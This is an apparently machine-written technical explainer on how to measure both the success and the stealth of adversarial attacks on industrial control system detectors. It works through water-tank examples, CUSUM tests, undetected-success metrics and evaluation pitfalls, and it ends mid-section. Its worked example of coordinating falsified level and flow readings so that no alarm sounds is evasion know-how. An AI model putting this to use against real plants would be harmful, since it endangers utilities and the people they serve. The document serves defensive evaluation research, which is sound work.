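# Measuring success and stealth together in adversarial attacks on industrial control and cyber-physical systems

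## Industrial control systems, their detectors and the attacks tested against them

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of sensors, controllers, actuators and supervisory computers that runs a plant such as a waterworks, a refinery or a power station. It is one kind of cyber-physical system (CPS), a system in which networked computers control a physical process. Some plants now use models trained on their own data, often to raise an alarm when readings are inconsistent with each other. Researchers attack these models to learn how far an operator could rely on them. Their main measure is usually the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal, whether or not anyone notices. The ASR alone therefore does not show that an attack that succeeds nine times in ten but always sets off the alarm is a different threat from one that succeeds half the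 time without setting it off.

### The control loop and the models placed in it

A simple industrial control system might manage one water tank with an inlet valve, an outlet pump and a level sensor. The sensor sends the water level to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that opens the inlet valve when the level falls to 0.5 m and closes it at 0.8 m. The valve is an actuator, a part that acts on the water. The tank overflows at 1.1 m. A supervisory computer, usually called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), collects readings from every controller, displays them to the operators and sends them to any detector the plant has. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) used a tank with these three levels, in a room-size water treatment plant, to measure how far an attacker could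 change the water level without being detected.

The PLC acts on the reported water level, which an attacker can falsify. If the reported level is 0.6 m when the true level is 0.9 m, the valve stays open. An attacker can also tamper with the PLC itself, or with the actuator so that the pump keeps running after the PLC orders it to stop.

A trained model can fill several roles in this loop. A detector watches the readings and raises alarms. A fault classifier uses the same readings to identify the condition of the equipment, such as a leaking pump. A state predictor estimates a quantity needed in advance, such as the level in ten minutes, and a controller decides when the valve opens. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies, sorts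 such uses by their level in the plant. Some PLCs run small pre-trained models to detect anomalies locally or hold a safe state. Supervisory-level models look for early signs of equipment trouble, and site-level models forecast maintenance and advise operators. Large language models typically sit higher up, in the business networks, so the models closest to the physical process are mostly predictive ones trained on sensor data.

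What an attacker gains depends on which component they fool. Fooling the tank's detector keeps it from raising an alarm, and fooling its fault classifier delays a repair. Only a controller's wrong output moves the water directly.

### How a detector raises an alarm

The simplest detector is a limit alarm, which sounds when one reading passes a fixed bound, such as a reported level of 0.9 m. Most of the detectors that researchers attack compare the readings with those expected from a model of the plant.

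For the tank the model can be ordinary physics. Water that flows in and does not flow out must raise the level, so with base area $A$, time step $\Delta t$ and flows $Q^{in}$ and $Q^{out}$ the predicted next level is

$$\hat h(k+1) = h(k) + \frac{\Delta t\,\bigl(Q^{in}(k) - Q^{out}(k)\bigr)}{A}.$$

Suppose the tank has a base of 2 m², an inflow of 4 litres a second and an outflow of 2 litres a second, and the sensor reports the level every ten seconds. The level should then rise by 10 mm between readings. If it rises by 9 mm, the 1 mm difference is the residual, $r(k)$. The detector turns the residual into a score and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

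When nobody can write down the equations for a system's physics, a neural network can be used instead. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) attacked detectors built on an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. Because it is trained only on normal operation, it reproduces normal readings closely and abnormal ones badly. The residual here is the difference between each reading and its reproduction, and the score is the mean of the squared residuals over all $n$ sensors. Because the score is an average, a large error in one of eighty sensors adds only an eightieth of its square to the score.

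*FEVA-ICS* (Ghosh, Meshram and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on industrial detectors, describes the full detection chain as preprocessing, model and post-processing. Preprocessing cuts the readings into time windows or summarises them, and post-processing applies the threshold. Any of these steps can determine whether an attack raises an alarm, but Ghosh and colleagues say that papers often document the preprocessing poorly.

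The threshold fixes the nominal alarm rate, which is how often the detector raises an alarm when there is no attack. *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores on held-back validation data. The detector that Erba and colleagues attacked uses the 99.5th percentile of training scores. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) fixes the false-alarm rate in advance and reports results at 0.1%. The tank produces 8,640 readings a day, so if its detector judged each one separately, these settings would mean roughly 430, 43 and 9 false alarms a day. No control room would have the staff to handle 430, but a detector at that setting might well catch an attack that evades it at the 0.1% setting, so a claim of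 stealth means little without the nominal alarm rate.

### Stateless tests and CUSUM

A stateless test judges each residual alone: alarm if $|r(k)|$ exceeds the threshold. A stateful test accumulates residuals over time, so that a small but persistent deviation eventually counts. The best-known stateful test is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which Urbina and colleagues use in the form

$$S(k+1) = \max\bigl(0,\; S(k) + |r(k)| - \delta\bigr), \qquad S(0) = 0.$$

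The allowance $\delta$ is a little larger than the typical residual in normal operation, so that noise drains out of the sum instead of piling up. When $S$ passes its threshold the detector raises an alarm and the sum restarts at zero. For their tank Urbina and colleagues chose $\delta$ = 0.002 m, or 2 mm. Suppose the stateless threshold is 6 mm and the CUSUM threshold 8 mm (both values are only illustrative), and five residuals arrive:

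| Step k | Residual size (mm) | Residual size minus δ (mm) | S(k+1) (mm) | Stateless alarm | CUSUM alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | no | no |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | no | no |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 | no | no |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 7 | no | no |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 10 | no | yes |

No single residual reaches 6 mm, so the stateless test raises no alarm, while the CUSUM test raises one at the fifth reading. Urbina and colleagues surveyed earlier work and found that the vast majority of papers used stateless tests. Autoencoders are often paired with an averaging window, which triggers an alarm only if the mean score over the last several steps is too high. This is a mild form of stateful test.

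CUSUM misses attacks that keep the residual at or below $\delta$, however long they last, because such residuals add nothing to the sum. It also assumes that the statistics of normal noise stay constant over time, which may not be true of a trained model's errors. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) reports a false-positive rate above 95% when CUSUM monitored a learned predictor's errors on robot locomotion tasks with no disturbance present. A water tank changes less abruptly than a walking robot, so this figure may not apply to it. But anyone who uses CUSUM to monitor a neural network's errors should first test it on a long attack-free record from the same plant.

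### Four goals that papers call success

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to make a trained model get it wrong. *DeepProv* (2025), a paper on repairing neural networks, gives the standard formal definition. The attacker takes an input $x$ that the model $f$ classifies correctly and adds a change $d$ whose size stays below a limit $\varepsilon$, called the perturbation budget. The attack succeeds if $f(x+d)$ is no longer the true class.

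That definition is adequate for image classification, but in an industrial plant it doesn't specify which model the attacker has fooled or for what purpose. The papers specify these in four different ways.

Some attacks aim to change a model's output. Chebolu and colleagues tested attacks on models that use recordings from a hydraulic test rig to predict the condition of a cooler, a valve, a pump and an accumulator. They counted an attack as harmful if it made a model predict a healthier condition than the true one. A separate detector monitored the same data. The attack that followed the prediction model's gradient, the direction in which its output changes fastest, caused such errors most often, but it also triggered the detector's alarm in at least 94.8% of cases. If a plant's operators respond to alarms, this attack would be close to the weakest of those compared.

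A concealment attack instead alters the reported data to hide an existing physical anomaly that the detector would otherwise flag. Stuxnet, the malware that altered the speed of nuclear centrifuges, also falsified the readings sent to the monitoring side. Erba and colleagues define the success of concealment through the detector's recall, the share of attack time that it flags. Recall closer to zero means better concealment. This definition equates success with evading the detector under attack, and it doesn't measure how much damage the false readings concealed.

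In an alert-fatigue attack, the attacker instead alters normal data to cause false alarms, so that operators tire and stop responding to true ones. CISA lists this effect as a hazard even without an attacker, because alarm errors add to operators' mental load and can lead to further human error. Every success of such an attack is an alarm, so the share of successes that raised no alarm is not a meaningful measure of it. Ghosh and colleagues treat concealment and alert fatigue as two goals of one adversary, and their attack method keeps whichever change flips the most predictions. Counting only flips would combine hidden attacks with false alarms, although the two have opposite consequences in the control room.

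Success can also be measured as physical harm, or impact, in units of the process. In the tank experiments of Urbina and colleagues, the attacker reported a level that rose more slowly than the water. The attack succeeded if the true level was at least 0.3 m above the reported level when the latter reached 0.8 m, because the tank's rim is at 1.1 m. Of the three rates of false increase they show, two reached the overflow mark, but only one of these spilled water. The third displaced the level without overflow. All three would count as successes if the criterion were any wrong reading that the PLC accepted.

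### Where the success rate comes from

The usual formula belongs to computer vision, where research on adversarial inputs took off after 2014. Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, a survey of the field, write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i,$$

where $N$ counts the items that the model got right before the attack, and $F_i$ is 1 if it still gets item $i$ right under attack and 0 otherwise. Suppose the tank's fault classifier labels 90 of 100 recordings correctly and, after the attack, only 18 of those 90. The ASR is 1 − 18/90, or 80%.

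*Generating Realistic Adversarial Examples for Business Processes using Variational Autoencoders* (2024) instead divides the number of inputs whose prediction changed by the total number of inputs. If the attack leaves the ten misread recordings as they were, the same experiment yields 72%. Neither version accounts for alarms. The undetected success rate is the share of all attempts that reach the goal and raise no alarm within a stated time. If a detector flagged 63 of the 72 altered recordings, this rate would be 9%, while the other two figures would stay the same.

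The omission did little harm when the formula was first used, on image classifiers, because a typical classifier has no second system checking whether the pixels are consistent with one another. The only other observer is a person looking at the picture, and researchers kept the change small so that a person would not notice it.

### Three meanings of "stealthy"

The habit of keeping changes small has given the word "stealthy" several senses. One is that the change to the data is small. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, describe three common measures of size. $L_0$ counts the altered values, $L_2$ is the Euclidean distance and $L_\infty$ is the largest single change. Image research uses all three to approximate what a human eye would notice. The industrial papers adopted these measures without the link to human vision. Erba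 and colleagues limit the number of sensors the attacker may alter, which is $L_0$. Chebolu and colleagues bound a Euclidean norm, and Ghosh and colleagues cap the change to each sensor at a fraction of its range, a version of $L_\infty$.

Control engineers call an attack stealthy if the detector raises no alarm. Urbina and colleagues count an attack as stealthy if it keeps the detection statistic below the threshold, regardless of the size of the change.

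An attack can also be stealthy in the sense that no person notices it. Wei and colleagues use "stealthiness" for attacks that escape human eyes. Blakely applies this sense to the control room, with disturbances designed to pass an operator's inspection. Some are small, infrequent setpoint changes that each look like something an operator might have done. The evaluation covers eleven detectors but no operators, so it is still an assumption that a person would overlook these changes.

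A small change to a sensor reading can still trigger a detector, as the tank example shows. If the water rises by 10 mm per reading, as before, and the attacker adds 10 mm to one level reading, the change is only about one per cent of the tank's height. But the flow meters account for a rise of 10 mm while the level sensor reports a rise of 20 mm, so the residual is 10 mm and the stateless alarm sounds.

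If the attacker instead reports a level that starts at the true 0.5 m and rises by only 5 mm per reading, the residual is 5 mm each time. That is too small for the stateless test, but CUSUM climbs from 3 to 6 to 9 mm and triggers an alarm at the third reading. An attacker who also controls the inflow meter can avoid this alarm by reporting 3 litres a second when the true flow is 4. The reported flow then implies a net inflow of 1 litre a second, which would raise the level in a 2 m² tank by exactly 5 mm in ten seconds. This matches the reported level, so the residual is zero and neither test raises an alarm. After ten minutes the reported level reaches 0.8 m and the PLC closes the valve, but the water is already at the rim. The level reading is wrong by 300 mm, thirty times the change that triggered the alarm in the first case, and the limit alarm at 0.9 m has not sounded.

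Chebolu and colleagues explain that a detector constrains only the combinations of readings that its residual responds to, so a coordinated change along any other combination leaves the residual almost unchanged. Two of Blakely's disturbances use this principle. One moves coupled channels together so that the physical relations still hold, and the other moves several temperature sensors at once so that the spatial pattern stays plausible.

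Coordination is hard, though, when the attacker controls only some of the readings. Erba and colleagues tested replay attacks, in which the attacker substitutes readings recorded on a normal day. These attacks increased the number of alarms unless the attacker controlled about 95% of all readings, because the replayed readings no longer matched the rest. The tank's blind spot also depends on the particular set of checks used. The model that Urbina and colleagues used assumes a constant inflow whenever the valve is open, so it uses no inflow reading that an attacker could falsify, and the 5 mm residual would return.

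### What the attacker knows

An attacker's ability to find such a blind spot depends on knowledge and access. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's structure and parameters. For attacks on a plant, Erba and colleagues also include knowledge of the exact thresholds and the current estimate of the plant's state. In a black-box attack, the model's internals are hidden from the attacker. Grey-box attacks fall between the two, but definitions vary. Wei and colleagues use the term when the attacker knows the structure but not the parameters, while Guesmi and colleagues use it for attacks built on one model and transferred to another.

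Studies define "black-box" attacks differently, and the difference affects stealth. In image research, a black-box attacker sends the model many trial inputs and learns from its outputs. Ghosh and colleagues allow this in a plant too, so their attacker can probe the detector and see whether it raises an alert. Erba and colleagues rule it out because a trial input to a working detector may itself raise the alarm. Their black-box attacker can only listen to the plant's traffic and train a separate model on it. This assumption seems more realistic for a live plant, unless the attacker has a private copy of the detector to practise on. When researchers do allow queries, they should include the alarms those queries raise in their measure of stealth.

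Erba and colleagues also distinguish an attacker's knowledge of the detector from control over the data. An attacker may be able to read every sensor but write to only a few, or may have captured one substation and be able to read and write only there. In the tank example above, the detector stayed the same, and the outcome depended on whether the attacker controlled only the level sensor or the flow meter as well.

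Urbina and colleagues make the most demanding assumption, an adaptive attacker who knows the detector and changes the attack whenever the threshold changes. The detection rate against this attacker is zero by construction, so they instead compare the impact of undetected attacks with the frequency of false alarms. Blakely's disturbances are not optimised against any detector, so a good detection rate against them is weaker evidence of safety.

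### The water datasets

Much of the published evidence comes from three public datasets. SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) contains 11 days of readings from 51 sensors and actuators in a physical water treatment testbed. About 12% of its 449,920 records were taken during attacks. WADI (Water Distribution), from a testbed at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, covers 14 days of normal operation followed by two days that contain 15 attacks. BATADAL is a simulation of a water distribution network with 43 measured variables, made for a detection contest in 2016 and 2017. It includes a year of normal data and 14 attacks.

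Blakely points out that SWaT and WADI are purpose-built plants attacked by their own operators, which is quite different from a hostile outsider attacking a working utility. BATADAL's organisers had already concealed some of the attacks by hand, so a detection rate on the original files reflects both the difficulty of detecting an attack and the difficulty of detecting a concealed one. Erba and colleagues regenerated the attacks without that concealment before adding their own.

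## How to count successful attacks that go undetected

A detection rate on one of these datasets measures how often attacks raise an alarm, while an attack success rate measures how often attackers reach their goals. To find out how often attacks do harm without an alarm, researchers have to record whether each attempt succeeded and whether it raised an alarm, then count the attempts that succeeded without one.

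### Four outcomes of an attempt

An attempt either reaches its goal or misses it, and the detector either raises an alarm or stays quiet. As shares of all attempts, the four combinations are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reached | S − J | J | S |
| Goal missed | 1 − S − U + J | U − J | 1 − S |
| Total | 1 − U | U | 1 |

Here S is the attack success rate (ASR). U is the undetected share, which includes attempts that achieved nothing. J (for "joint") is the undetected success rate. Dividing J by S gives the conditional rate

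$$P(\text{no alarm} \mid \text{success}) = \frac{J}{S},$$

the share of successful attacks that the detector missed. A plant owner who wants to know how often an attempt would do unnoticed harm needs J. An engineer who wants to know how well the detector catches the attacks that matter needs J/S.

Image researchers arrived at J when they began putting detectors in front of classifiers. *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) argued that an attack on such a system succeeds only if it both changes the prediction and evades detection, and noted that earlier work had scored the two separately. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019) proposed J under the name "undetected rate". It objected to the plain detection rate because a detector does not need to catch failed attacks. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (2020)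 then reported the success rate, the false-positive rate and the undetected rate together. Among the industrial papers, Chebolu and colleagues report success, alarms and their joint outcome on the same cases in their hydraulic experiment.

### What separate rates leave open

Many studies publish a success rate and a detection rate without J. In *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms* (2026), a study of drone swarms that use a language model, the success rate covers all time slots, the detection rate covers only the slots that the attacker disturbed, and the false-positive rate comes from clean runs. Nobody can calculate J from rates like these. Even when S and U come from the same attempts, they only put limits on it:

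$$\max(0,\; S+U-1) \;\le\; J \;\le\; \min(S,\,U).$$

The upper limit holds because every undetected success is both a success and an undetected attempt. The lower limit holds because the successes that raised an alarm (S − J) cannot outnumber all attempts that raised an alarm (1 − U), so J is at least S + U − 1.

The limits can be wide, as an invented example shows. Two attacks, A and B, each make 200 attempts against the same plant, with the same detector and threshold:

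| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reached, no alarm | 10 | 48 |
| Goal reached, alarm | 170 | 12 |
| Goal missed, no alarm | 2 | 102 |
| Goal missed, alarm | 18 | 38 |
| Attack success rate, S | 90% | 30% |
| Undetected share, U | 6% | 75% |
| Undetected success rate, J | 5% | 24% |
| Successes that the detector missed, J/S | 5.6% | 80% |

Measured by J, attack B is almost five times as dangerous as attack A, even though A's ASR is three times B's. If the study had published only S and U, a reader could work out that J lies between 0% and 6% for A and between 5% and 30% for B. These ranges overlap slightly, so the reader couldn't be certain which attack does more unnoticed harm.

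*Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021) calculates success under detection as the ASR times the detector's miss rate. This is correct if the miss rate is measured only on successful attacks, because the product is then S × J/S. If it is measured on all attempts, the product is S × U, which equals J only when success and alarms are independent. For attack B the error happens to be small (22.5% instead of 24%). But if only 10 of B's 60 successes had gone undetected, along with all 140 of its failures, S, U and their product would not change, but J would be 5%. Something like this is plausible in a plant, because a change large enough to move the process is also more likely to disturb the residual.

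### Alarms that would have sounded anyway

Detectors also raise alarms when nobody is attacking. If each window of normal data has a probability α of a false alarm and the windows are independent, *n* windows pass quietly with probability $(1-\alpha)^n$. With a 1% false-positive rate and 60 windows,

$$0.99^{60} \approx 0.55.$$

A detector that scores the plant once a minute would therefore raise at least one alarm in 45% of normal hours. If it also raised an alarm in 45% of runs of an hour-long attack, that would be no evidence that it can detect the attack. The alarm rate under attack is meaningful only when compared with the alarm rate over normal periods of the same length.

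Suppose instead that 80% of the attacked hours contain an alarm. If false alarms still occur in 45% of hours, independently of the attack, the detector has responded to the attack in (0.80 − 0.45)/(1 − 0.45), or 64%, of the hours that would otherwise have had no alarm.

The assumption that windows are independent often fails in real plants. Neighbouring windows may share data, and a disturbance that causes one false alarm may last long enough to cause several. If false alarms always came in bursts of five windows, nearly nine in ten normal hours would have no alarm at the same 1% rate. Measuring the baseline is safer than calculating it, and can be done by cutting a long attack-free record into stretches as long as the attack and counting how many contain an alarm.

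Some attacks push the alarm rate below normal. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) simulated a car with automatic lane keeping while an attacker falsified its reported lateral position for 9.6 seconds. One monitor, which squares the residuals and scales them by their normal spread, flagged 0.3% of samples during the attack, although its threshold allowed 1% in normal driving. In *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), the same kind of monitor flagged 0.7% of samples during an attack and 0.91% without one.

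A detector that is triggered only by too many alarms will miss such a drop. But if operators expect regular false alarms, a lack of alarms is suspicious. Gualandi and Papadopoulos (2023), in *Worst-Case Impact Assessment of Multi-Alarm Stealth Attacks Against Control Systems*, simulated a mass on a spring with a CUSUM detector that raises a false alarm about every 30 samples. A second check counts the alarms in each 330 samples, where 11 are expected, and accepts 10 to 12. This check caught an attack that raised no alarms but missed one that raised ten. For a plant with such a check, J should count the successful attacks that raised a normal number of alarms, even if that number isn't zero.

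The success rate may also need a baseline. In the drone study, an attack succeeds when the swarm carries out exactly the task assignment the attacker wanted, which a random scheduler would produce in 0.0125% of slots. The undefended swarm carried it out in 6.6% of slots, or 528 times the chance rate, and the defended swarm in 0.1%, or 8 times the chance rate. The same problem arises in a plant if tanks sometimes overflow or batches spoil without an attacker.

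### Alarms that come too late

An alarm prevents harm only if a person or automatic system can respond in time. Suppose a detector raises an alarm 2 minutes into an attack, the attack damages a pump at minute 5, and the response takes 10 minutes. The response is complete at minute 12, 7 minutes after the damage. J excludes this attempt because the detector raised an alarm, even though the response came too late to prevent the damage.

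A time-aware version of J corrects this. For each attempt $i$, let $T_i^{harm}$ be the time at which the attack reaches its goal and $T_i^{alarm}$ the time of the first alarm, both measured from the start of the attack and infinite if the event never happens. Let $R$ be the time that the plant needs to respond. Then

$$J(R) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\,T_i^{harm} < \infty \;\text{ and }\; T_i^{alarm} + R > T_i^{harm}\right],$$

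where the bracket counts 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. With $R = 0$, an alarm saves the attempt from being counted if it sounds no later than the harm. J(R) can only rise as the response gets slower. Once $R$ is longer than any attack takes to do harm, J(R) equals S, so the plain success rate is the right measure for a plant whose response always comes too late.

In the tank example, an attacker who falsified only the level sensor triggered the CUSUM alarm at the third reading, 30 seconds into the attack. The water needed ten minutes to reach the rim, which left nine and a half minutes to respond. An operator in the control room could stop the inflow in that time, but a technician who has to drive to an unstaffed pumping station might not. Researchers rarely know a plant's response time, but they can publish J(R) for several values of R and let each plant's operator pick the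 one that fits. The response times have to come from incident reports and operators.

The time to harm can also depend on the detector, because an attacker staying below its threshold may have to act slowly. Urbina and colleagues estimated how long an attacker would need to bring the water in their testbed below pH 5 undetected. It would take over five minutes when the detector used the most detailed of three models, and less than three minutes with either of the others. The extra time helps only if something else, such as a manual pH test, can reveal the attack.

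Some existing scores for anomaly detectors include a deadline. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), a survey of these scores, describes one that counts a detection only if it falls within the first *k* time steps of the anomaly. Another gives credit only for the part of the anomaly after the first correct alarm, because detection is assumed to stop further damage. A fixed *k* works if all attacks need about the same time to do harm. J(R) lets the deadline differ between attempts, but the researcher must record when the harm occurred, which is impossible if the experiment only changes a model's output on stored data.

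### Samples, attacks and repeated attempts

A detector that flags 6 of the 60 windows in each of ten attacks has detected 10% of the windows and 100% of the attacks. Papers may call either number the detection rate.

In the car simulation, whether the attack succeeds depends on this choice. Ud din and Ahmed count an attack as successful if the car strays at least 0.9 m, half the width of the lane, and none of seven monitors flags more than 3% of samples, which is the normal 1% plus a margin of two percentage points. Their attack moved the car 1.25 m off course. The car produces 1,000 samples a second, and the most sensitive monitor flagged 2.4% of the 9,600 samples during the attack, or about 230. If a single flagged sample counted as a detection, this attack would fail. But every normal drive would then count as an attack too, since 9.6 seconds of normal driving would contain about 96 flagged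 samples. What a driver would notice depends on how the car turns flagged samples into a warning, for instance by requiring fifty in a row.

Their criterion also checks each monitor separately. If the car responded whenever any monitor raised an alarm, the relevant figure would be the share of samples that at least one monitor flagged. Given the individual rates, that share could be between 2.4% and 10.2%, depending on how often the monitors flag the same samples. The baseline for normal driving would have to combine the monitors in the same way.

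Attackers who fail undetected can try again, so measuring only single attempts may understate the risk. Suppose the attacker in the invented example repeats attack B until it either succeeds or raises an alarm, and that the attempts are independent. Each attempt has a 24% chance of an undetected success, a 25% chance of an alarm and a 51% chance of an undetected failure. The chance that the series ends in an undetected success is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.25), or 49%, about twice the J of a single attempt. For attack A, which rarely fails undetected, the chance stays at about 5%. Readers can do this calculation for any study that publishes both J and the share of all attempts that raise an alarm.

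### What to divide by

The attack on the fault classifier described earlier had 9 undetected successes, which is 9% of all 100 recordings, 10% of the 90 that the classifier had got right, and 12.5% of the 72 successful attacks. Chebolu and colleagues divide only by the cases that the model had got right and the detector had not already flagged. This isolates what the attack changed, but it also excludes existing false alarms, so the result can be higher than the rate in a working plant, where an operator might have responded to one of those alarms.

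Joint and conditional rates can differ greatly in practice. *SkillHarm* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, sorts every run into four outcomes according to whether the attack succeeded and whether the agent still completed the user's task. Task completion matters because a failure might make the user suspicious. In one of the study's two attack settings, the attack succeeded and the agent completed the task in 30.1% of all runs on average, but the agent completed the task in 48.1% of the runs where the attack succeeded. Quoting the larger figure as a share of all attempts would overstate the threat by more than half.

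### Thresholds and perturbation budgets

Researchers should fix the detector's threshold on normal data before they test the attack. According to *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026), the standard protocol in time-series research is to try many thresholds on the labelled test data and report the best score. A plant operator can't do this because they have no labelled record of the next attack, so the reported score overstates the detector's performance and makes J look too low.

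Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, advised researchers to publish at least the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) reports SR@5, which is J with the detector's false-positive rate set to 5%. The paper notes that an SR@5 of 94% could mean that 94% of inputs fooled the classifier and the detector flagged none of them, or that all of them fooled it and the detector flagged 6%. An evaluation therefore needs to report J, S and U together.

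A threshold doesn't always deliver the rate for which it was chosen. Chebolu and colleagues set theirs to allow 5% false alarms, but one of their detectors then flagged only 3.18% of clean test data. With CUSUM, a rate per decision is awkward anyway, because the test may need few or many readings to reach a decision. Urbina and colleagues instead estimate the expected time between false alarms,

$$E[T_{fa}] \approx \frac{T_E}{n_{FA}},$$

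where $T_E$ is the length of an attack-free experiment and $n_{FA}$ the number of alarms in it. Operators can judge "one false alarm every three hours" more easily than "0.1% of decisions".

The perturbation budget needs similar care, because J may not rise with it. A very small change may have no effect on the process and a very large one may trigger the alarm every time, in which case J is highest somewhere in between. When ud din and Ahmed made the false signal four times as large, the car strayed 4.60 m instead of 1.25 m, but the smaller setting was the largest that kept two of their detectors at their normal alarm rates. A single budget could fall on either side of the peak, so it is more informative to plot J over several budgets, as Chebolu and colleagues do. Researchers who report only the peak should choose the budget on separate data, because the highest of several noisy estimates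 tends to be too high.

### Point adjustment

Studies that use recorded plant data often score detectors with point adjustment, which counts every sample of an attack as detected if the detector flags at least one of them. *Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* (2022), which worked with SWaT and WADI, defends this rule on the practical grounds that detecting the event is what matters in a real plant, and the number of times the detector's score crosses the threshold has little significance.

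That is a fair argument for counting whole attacks, but point adjustment treats only attacks as wholes and still counts false alarms sample by sample. In an illustration from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), it raises recall from 0.20 to 0.79 with the detector's output unchanged. The F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flagged samples that were truly anomalous, rises from 0.32 to 0.85.

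Long attacks make this worse. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*, say that anomalies in the usual benchmarks generally last between 100 and 5,000 time steps. A detector that flags 1% of samples at random has a 63% chance of flagging at least one step of a 100-step anomaly, and is almost certain to flag one in a 1,000-step anomaly. Point adjustment then counts the whole anomaly as detected. Kim and colleagues found that random scores could beat most leading detectors under this rule. A study that uses point adjustment to measure stealth will therefore tend to overstate detection and understate J.

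Their replacement, PA%K, gives credit for the whole anomaly only if the detector flagged more than K per cent of it. Lyu tested this and other replacements with random detectors, which have no skill. With one attempt, the random detectors reached 90% of the best real detector's score on at most 11% of 250 test series, whichever replacement was used. With the best of three attempts, they reached that score on a quarter of the series under affiliation-F1, a popular replacement, but did not do so under PA%K even with 41 attempts. SWaT and WADI were not among the benchmarks, so these numbers may not carry over to water plants. But reporting the best of several runs inflates results in the same way when a researcher tries an attack with several random seeds and publishes the most successful.

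An attack study can more simply count whole episodes, reporting the share of attacks that contain an alarm next to the share of equally long normal periods that contain one. This still satisfies the practical argument for point adjustment, but doesn't credit a detector for alarms that occur during an attack by chance.

### How much a few runs can show

Suppose a team runs an attack 20 times and the detector never raises an alarm. The true alarm rate could still be about 14%, because an attack with that rate would get through 20 independent runs without an alarm 5% of the time. In general, after *n* runs without an alarm, the upper 95% limit on the alarm rate is

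$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

In the invented example, 200 attempts per attack are enough to separate the two undetected success rates. The 95% confidence intervals, calculated by Wilson's method (a standard one for proportions), are 2.7% to 9.0% for A and 18.6% to 30.4% for B. With 20 attempts each, and one undetected success for A and five for B, the intervals would be roughly 1% to 24% and 11% to 47%, and the ranking would be uncertain.

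The number of trials has to match the unit of analysis. The car simulation averages its results over three runs, which together contain 28,800 attacked samples. Samples a millisecond apart are far from independent, so a confidence interval that treated them as separate trials would be much too narrow. Even if all three runs met the criterion for a stealthy attack, the true failure rate across runs could still be as high as 63%.

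False-alarm estimates have the same weakness. Urbina and colleagues ran their tank for eight hours without an attack to estimate the time between false alarms, and recommended a threshold that gives one about every 170 minutes, or about three in the whole experiment. If alarms occur independently, three in eight hours is compatible with a true rate between about one an hour and one every thirteen hours.

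### When a success rate alone is enough

Publishing only the ASR is defensible. Neither J nor J(R) can exceed S, so the ASR sets an upper bound on the undetected harm an attempt can do. It also requires no assumptions about the detector, the threshold or the operators. A company that sells a fault classifier can't know which detector each customer will run beside it, and some customers will have none. *SIR* (2026), which covers the related field of attacks on AI agents that operate a computer for a user, argues that success alone remains a valid security metric because an attack that also ruins the user's task is still harmful. Its attack succeeded in 60% of attempts on one model, and in 54% without ruining the task. On a newer model both figures were 24%, so omitting the second would have lost no information.

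The bound is most useful when it is low. If the strongest known attack fools a classifier 2% of the time, a single attempt with that attack has at most a 2% chance of succeeding without an alarm, whatever detector the plant uses. A high ASR is much less informative. The hydraulic attack that caused the most errors almost always triggered the alarm, so its success rate was a valid upper bound but a poor estimate of the threat to a plant that responds to alarms.

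The ASR is also the right measure when harm comes faster than any response. In the car simulation, one of the cruder attacks froze the reported position and moved the car as much as 64 m off course. The most sensitive monitor flagged 66% of the samples. But the car was outside its lane for 8.96 of the 9.6 seconds, so it must have left within about 0.64 seconds of the start, before a driver could have reacted to any alarm.

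ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, bases its risk score on impact and feasibility, and gives both the frozen signal and the stealthy attack the maximum of 5. ud din and Ahmed object that this ignores detection. They scale the score by the share of samples that the best monitor misses, which lowers the frozen signal to 2.35 and the stealthy attack to 4.91. This adjustment makes sense if alarms lead to a timely response. Equal scores seem more accurate for the moment when the car leaves its lane, unless the car can react automatically, but an alarm could make a large difference in the nine seconds that follow.

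The bound applies only to what the researcher tested, which is a single attempt on one component under one perturbation budget. The attacker who repeated attack B had a 49% chance of an undetected success, although the ASR was 30%. An attacker who can make larger changes to the data, or who tampers with the pump directly, may do harm that the ASR measured on the classifier doesn't limit.

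## What control theory says about undetected damage

Experiments can count only the attacks that somebody has tried. Control theorists start instead from equations for the plant and its detector, and calculate the most harm that any attack could do while detection stays below a chosen limit:

$$\max_{a}\ \text{harm}(a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{detectability}(a)\le \text{limit},$$

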